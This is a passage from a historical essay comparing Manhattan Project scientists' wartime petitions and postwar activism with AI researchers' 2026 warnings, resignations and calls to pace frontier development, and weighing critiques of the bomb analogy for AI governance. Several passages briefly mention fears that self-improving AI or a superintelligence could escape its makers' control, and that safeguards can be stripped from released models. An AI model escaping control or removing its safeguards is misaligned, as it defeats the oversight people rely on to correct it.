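Most of the later protest came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab. One reason was that its scientists had spare time. By 1943 the main work had moved to other sites, as the political scientist John Mark Hansen explains in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. Another reason was that some of them had seen science serve a government before. James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, had been an officer in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War. His friend Bohr criticised him harshly for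 it, and Franck came to regret it deeply.

In June 1945 Franck chaired a committee whose members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The Franck Report argued that if the United States made a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb, it would lose the goodwill it needed for international control and set off an arms race. It called for a demonstration or a proper warning first. Franck took the report to Washington and left it for the Secretary of War.

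That month the Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb, asked its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton to look for a harmless demonstration that might make Japan surrender. They considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work. They may have been right, but all four had spent years trying to make the bomb succeed, and the government had no second opinion from anyone who hadn't. The ignition check three years before had also lacked an independent second opinion.

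Szilard had meanwhile tried politics, calling in late May on James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that the country had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason that should have played no part in the decision. Szilard left wishing that he had been born in America and gone into politics, and that Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics.

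Szilard's petition to Truman is dated 17 July 1945, the day after Trinity, and has 70 signatures including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities and the danger of an arms race. The petition is milder than its reputation, since the signers did not ask him to give up the bomb.

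Szilard asked Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos. Teller went to Oppenheimer, who told him that people in Washington were already considering the matter and the scientists should stay out of it. Nobody at Los Alamos signed. Teller himself favored using the bomb, and argued that people who had seen what it did would be more anxious to keep the peace. Most of the scientists who considered the question expected instead that using it once would make it easier to use again. Ord suspects that both effects are real and can't say which is stronger.

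Szilard met Byrnes weeks before he finished the petition, which he sent up the project's chain of command. Compton passed it on, Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, never saw it. Groves had already been looking, without success, for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Ord says the petition failed because it went through Byrnes, but this confuses the petition with Szilard's earlier meeting.

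The petition might not have changed much even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam that partly met the signers' wishes but did not mention a new kind of weapon. The Chicago scientists were also divided. When the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of them in July, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by full use if Japan still refused to surrender. Another 26 per cent preferred an experiment in America with Japanese observers, and 15 per cent favoured whatever military use would end the war with the fewest Allied casualties. Only 2 per cent wanted to keep the bomb secret and out of combat.

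### Did it do any good?

Ord concludes that the scientists had significant foresight and tried very hard, but did not obviously do good overall. They foresaw the arms race years before most politicians did, but they helped cause it by building the bomb and unwittingly supplying Soviet spies with its secrets.

Hansen judges the scientists more kindly. Drawing on *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the historian Alice Kimball Smith's account of the scientists' movement, he thinks they "acquitted themselves well". He counts the Einstein letter as the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with Einstein's own regret. His better evidence is what the scientists did after the war. The Chicago scientists gave lectures, wrote for newspapers and founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They and colleagues from the other sites campaigned for the Atomic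 Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear work under a civilian agency. Later they backed test bans and arms control. Hansen believes these efforts helped prevent nuclear weapons from being used in war again after 1945. Fear of retaliation could explain that just as well, but the Act was a real achievement.

The two writers are mostly judging different years. During the war, every appeal had to go through a few officials or leaders, any of whom could stop it, and one always did. From August 1945, the scientists could speak to voters and Congress, and they had much more success.

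### Leaving and signing in 2026

Tallarita finds two more reasons in Rhodes. One is that nuclear weapons became a mark of national power, though this explains why governments wanted them after 1945 better than why physicists made the first. The other is disbelief in the danger. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever unlocked the energy in the atom could destroy the Earth, but he treated this as unlikely. Tallarita sees the same habit in himself. He read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about the danger ever since, but it has not changed how he lives. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will almost certainly build it. The bomb is weak support for that conclusion because it is a single case, and readers study it because its builders went ahead.

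Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 provided some evidence about motives inside the labs. In a public statement, the researcher said that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for caring about safety, according to the Slate newsletter *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?* (Philbrick, 2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes, as Soddy had not. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He asked researchers at all the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

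Rotblat also left, but he did so because Germany had dropped out of the race. Coxon's rivals were still racing when he left, and he did not trust what any of them would do if they won. He disputes the premise that having the technology first prevents the harm. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, so the physicists could assume that their own side's bomb would not harm them. Coxon fears that self-improving AI could escape its makers' control, in which case building it first would protect nobody.

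He was also free to say why he was leaving. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes intense attention and dozens of politicians calling for new safety rules. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anyone at Los Alamos who said the equivalent in public in 1944 would very likely have lost his post.

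Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers want the ability to slow down in case the world needs it. This is more cautious than the request to slow down described in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report that ABC7 Los Angeles ran.

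Szilard and Franck struggled to reach the people in charge, but the signers in 2026 included people in charge, such as Dario Amodei, who sees himself in Szilard, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their difficulty is competition, which puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. But executives can do more than petition. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

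The physicists drew wartime salaries, whereas many AI researchers own shares in their employers. A slowdown could cost these researchers a good deal of money, which makes their signatures more impressive. But if every company slows down together, the leaders keep their lead, so a shareholder can support an agreed pace much more easily than stopping alone. Hansen objects more broadly to companies making these decisions in private. The Chicago scientists thought such choices belonged to the public, and he regards corporate ownership of ideas as an obstacle much like the army secrecy they fought.

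Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. The physicists' influence was greatest before the Manhattan Project began, when Szilard, Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant got two governments to take the bomb seriously. By the summer of 1945 the army had its weapons and could ignore the people who had designed them. AI companies still need their researchers, so the researchers can bargain as well as petition. They may lose that leverage, because the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

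## How far the comparison with AI holds

Readers who take lessons for AI from Rhodes trust his account of the 1940s and assume that building AI is enough like building a bomb for those lessons to apply. Historians have criticised his account, and specialists in arms control and technology policy have criticised the comparison.

### A history told through physicists

The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the book in 1990 and called it historical journalism on a grand scale. He admired its detail and its portraits, but thought Rhodes sometimes chose vivid material over important material, neglected analysis and used sources uncritically. Robert Seidel, however, surveying books on the bomb the same year, thought Rhodes chose reliable sources and used them critically.

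Barton Hacker's review, also from 1990, matters more to readers in AI. He found no sustained attention to institutions in the book. A Nobel Prize or a Rockefeller grant arrives just when a scientist needs to study abroad or escape fascism, and Rhodes does not explain who gave the money or why. Rhodes often reduces the Manhattan Project to a physicist clashing with a soldier, although it rivalled the prewar American car industry in size. Hacker noticed that experiments fill far more pages than factory construction, and he suspected that Rhodes had wanted to write an epic, an "Atomiad".

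The budget supports Hacker's point. By Ord's breakdown, about 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project separated uranium-235. Another 20 per cent went to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos. All the scientific work, at Los Alamos and elsewhere, came to 8 per cent of the total, and construction to about two thirds. Around half a million people worked on the project over its course. Rhodes told Patel about the women at Oak Ridge who kept a needle in the right part of a dial without knowing what they were making. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes' Interview*, recorded in 2013, he also discussed Hanford and the chemical company DuPont's part in the project.

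Rhodes knew about the factories and chose to emphasise the physics, which suits a reader who works in a laboratory. In AI the counterparts of Oak Ridge are chip factories and data centres, and the people who pay for them strongly influence what gets built. A researcher at a frontier lab may overlook this and come away from the book thinking that a few dozen gifted people decide what happens to a new technology.

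Money is a poor measure of what the scientists contributed. Ord divides the work into "insight", which a few talented people supply, and "grind", which a government can buy. Scientists were cheap to hire, but only about 6,000 to 10,000 took part, and no country could have found many more of the best ones during the war. Ord doubts that Los Alamos could have finished the implosion bomb in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

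He also lists 16 people who changed the course of events. They include Szilard, Fermi and Oppenheimer, but also Roosevelt, Churchill, Truman, the spy John Cairncross and General Groves, whose appointment he calls a major turning point. Lyman Briggs and Vannevar Bush are on the list because they held the American programme back. Several of these people mattered because of the office they held, so the list is only partly encouraging to a researcher who hopes talent will bring influence.

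Ord warns that his choice of people is subjective and favours those whose actions are easy to see. He also chose them knowing who had turned out to matter, so his list is a bad guide to how much influence a concerned person could have expected at the time. Much of his evidence comes from Rhodes, and a history told through individuals makes individuals look decisive. His comparisons between countries are stronger evidence. Five powers worked on the same problem, and American physicists went two years without considering the fast-neutron bomb that Frisch and Peierls had thought of in Britain.

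Later research has also changed the story of 1945. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) that Truman did not understand that Hiroshima was a city until after the bombing, and did not know that a second bomb was coming. In AIP's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, he explains how he reached this view. At Potsdam, Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". He had just discussed sparing Kyoto with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Wellerstein thinks Truman took their decision to mean that the bomb would not hit a city at all. Wellerstein has found no document from the time showing that Truman saw the final strike order.

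He calls this an interpretation, and a missing document proves little by itself. But if he is right, Truman did not understand what the army was about to do, so the scientists were not facing a president who knew the plan and rejected their advice. Basic facts about the target might have moved him more than moral arguments.

Wellerstein also admits that historians of science are biased towards putting scientists at the centre. He checks quotations against the original documents because, he says, historians keep citing pioneering works of the 1980s and 1990s without checking whether those works were right. He does not name Rhodes, but anyone relying on a 1986 book should take the warning seriously.

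### A weapon and a product

The Manhattan Project physicists knew what they were trying to make, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. By 1942 the physicists had half a century of atomic physics to draw on, as Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), and the remaining question was how to pack enough of the right atoms into a small enough space. After the Trinity test nobody doubted that they had succeeded. When Patel asked Rhodes about calls for a Manhattan Project for one cause or another, Rhodes similarly said that the wartime problem was special because the basic science was already known and Nobel laureates could work as engineers.

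This difference has shrunk since 2019. Martin and Halina thought that nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify a crash programme. They also thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, would put $30 billion, the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money, into a single technical goal. Scaling laws have since given companies a way to make progress by spending more, as isotope separation once did, and private investors have supplied far more than $30 billion. But companies racing for superintelligence still have no agreed finish like the Trinity test, and no obvious moment to stop and reconsider, as the physicists had when Germany surrendered.

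AI also has many more uses than fission. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that fission became important in world politics because of weapons. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial or to help armed forces with tasks such as making decisions.

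*AI and the A-bomb*, an article by Klyman and Piliero (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI is harder to police than nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. But an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The article makes civilian and military nuclear technology sound easier to separate than they are, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they have no comparable single measure for a language model.

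Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of existing chips. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful. They count the need for finite physical inputs as one fortunate similarity between AI and the bomb, and note that the United States and China held more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power in 2024.

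The history of uranium is closer to that of chips than this debate suggests. By the end of the war America and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but Ord notes that low-grade ore is common enough to make lasting control impossible. Separating the uranium isotopes was the hard part, and it became easier. Engineers in several countries gave up on gas centrifuges during the war. Small teams later got them to work with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Better algorithms are now lowering the cost of AI in much the same way.

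The comparison fails on copying. A state that gives away a bomb has to move a heavy, closely watched object across a border, while anyone can download an openly released model and cheaply strip out its safeguards. On the other hand, an old model is worth much less than an old bomb. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might be different and give its first owner a lasting advantage. That is a large concession, because many of Rhodes's readers at the frontier labs expect to build superintelligence.

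The two technologies also have different builders. The American government could put most of the relevant experts to work on one goal and threaten them with prison if they talked. AI researchers work for competing businesses, and Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Ord hoped in 2022 that AI would avoid the arms race dynamic of the 1940s, because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI is not a weapon. That seems less likely now that American officials talk openly of a race with China.

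Commercial competition reduces one danger that Ord describes, that of racing against a rival that isn't there. When the first reactor ran in late 1942, American scientists feared that Germany might have had one for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. They knew so little about the German programme that by mid-1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would make the best poison for a weapon of their own. They dropped the idea once further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it. AI companies are less likely to make this kind of mistake because they can test each other's products, though they know much less about each other's unreleased models.

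In America, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this authority with that of Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Neither can kill millions of people in half an hour, but each decides whether to release a model that others may later use for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. She thinks the analogy is a useful warning against leaving so much to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees similar unease about the heads of AI companies.

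Many people at the AI labs also fear that a system could escape its makers' control before anyone releases it. The Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a better parallel for that fear than a presidential order to use the bomb, since a single test might have caused the disaster. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), proposes nuclear winter as a model instead, because AI may disrupt global systems in slow and complicated ways. As an example of such indirect harm, Rhodes told Patel about researchers who had modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They estimated 20 million deaths from the explosions and fires, and up to two billion from the famine that followed.

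### "Manhattan Project 2"

According to Gibbons, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the race as "Manhattan Project 2". His department, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, has also declared online that AI is the next Manhattan Project and that the United States will win. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Los Alamos itself has agreed to run OpenAI's models on its supercomputers. By September 2026 Gibbons found comparisons with nuclear weapons throughout official rhetoric. But the new Manhattan Project is still more a slogan than a programme, since competing companies train the leading American models.

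Martin and Halina note that people who invoke the Manhattan Project borrow the authority of a famous success and imply that AI has a single finishing line, which the government should spend whatever it takes to cross first. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls the original a warning about what happens when the state takes over science and national rivalry replaces open inquiry. People who take the risk of catastrophe seriously have objected too, including Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who made his case in The Economist (CAIS, *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*, 2025). Ord's history gives the objectors some support, since the Soviets expanded their programme once they learned that others thought a bomb feasible.

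Others have drawn quite different policies from the same history. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the agency is part of what amounts to an export cartel for nuclear materials, and that a cartel needs something its members can withhold. They prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

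Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI rather than try to keep them from having it. The United States and the Soviet Union took that approach in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limits dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. But Klyman and Piliero do keep one idea from the nuclear age, the sharing of safety technology. By their account, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without the right code. Each side was safer if the other had the lock too, and they hope the United States and China will share AI safety techniques for the same reason.

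### Rhodes on AI

Rhodes is calmer about AI than many of his readers. He told The Information in August 2026 that the "moral panic" struck him first. He said every new technology brings the feeling that it will destroy the world. British preachers in the seventeenth century called coal the devil's excrement, and people protested against the first cars. In his view, societies slowly surround a technology with social, legal and moral controls until it becomes "a human artifact". He had said much the same to Anthropic's book club. He is now writing a comic novel in which stupid robots take over a world where only some very bright children are left.

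Rhodes sounded more worried in 2023. He told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy" and that people had no idea what was coming. He wanted laws to contain it, and thought laws had partly worked for nuclear weapons. The two interviews are consistent, because he can expect enormous changes and still expect people to manage them. But in his view, a managed technology can still be very dangerous. After almost eight decades of nuclear controls, he put the chance of someone exploding a nuclear weapon in anger within 50 years at probably more than 10 per cent.

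In comparing the bomb with AI, Rhodes was most interested in unintended consequences. He said every country that worked on the bomb expected to gain power from it, but the bomb limited what powerful states could do because they could no longer risk an all-out war with each other. By his figures, 15 million people died in 1943 from the war and the Holocaust, and wars have killed one to two million a year since 1945. Much else changed after 1945, so the bomb alone does not explain the decline. Rhodes stresses that the restraint on powerful states depends on a standing threat to destroy the human world.

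Those who expect AI to be an exception, as Amodei fears it may be, can give several reasons, though none is proof. People learn to control a technology gradually, and they have to survive their mistakes while they learn. Coal smoke killed people in British cities for some three centuries before Parliament passed effective clean-air laws in the 1950s. If a superintelligence escaped control, people might not get a second attempt. A list of false alarms about human extinction is also weak evidence, because nobody would have survived a true one to record it. And experts have been too dismissive in Rhodes's own subject. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called talk of atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, at most a few days before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

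### The later volumes

*The Making of the Atomic Bomb* ends before governments had built most of the controls that Rhodes has in mind. He continued the story in *Dark Sun* and two later books. *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) follows the Cold War arms build-up to Reagan and Gorbachev, and *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010) covers what came after.

The readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who recommend *Dark Sun* and *Arsenals of Folly* have a good case. In 2023, Patel placed AI researchers at about page 400 of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, but they have moved on since. They now sell the kind of system they were then predicting, and their questions about rivals, treaties and how far to go are the ones governments faced after 1945. A paper on international security on OpenAI's website also suggests the early Cold War as perhaps the closest parallel, because several powerful technologies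 arrived together and forced governments to rethink their security.

The Cold War also offers a less flattering picture of scientists. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, reviews a new history by Benjamin Wilson of Harvard, who argues that experts at universities and think tanks gained money and power by advising the government and advocating arms control. A doctrine of "development without deployment" kept research funded. Matias was struck by how much scientists' warnings from 1968 sounded like those about AI in 2026. Someone who knows only Szilard's story could easily miss that people may profit from a danger while sincerely warning about it.

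Ord's study stops at 1945, but he thinks the Cold War holds enough material for another of the same length, including the attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the accidents that nearly set them off. He also advises against relying on the bomb alone, because readers may fit their expectations too closely to one case. He suggests the space race, the code-breakers at Bletchley Park, radar and the sequencing of the human genome as examples of teams working urgently towards a clear goal, and semiconductors or the green revolution in farming as examples of slower, more scattered progress.

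Martin and Halina would add the electrical grid. Private companies built it piecemeal, amid disputes over who should control it, and it could not work on a large scale until governments regulated it. The grid is probably a better guide than the bomb to AI as a commercial product. But hardly anyone feared the grid might end civilisation, and people who fear that about AI will find more to study in what the physicists did.
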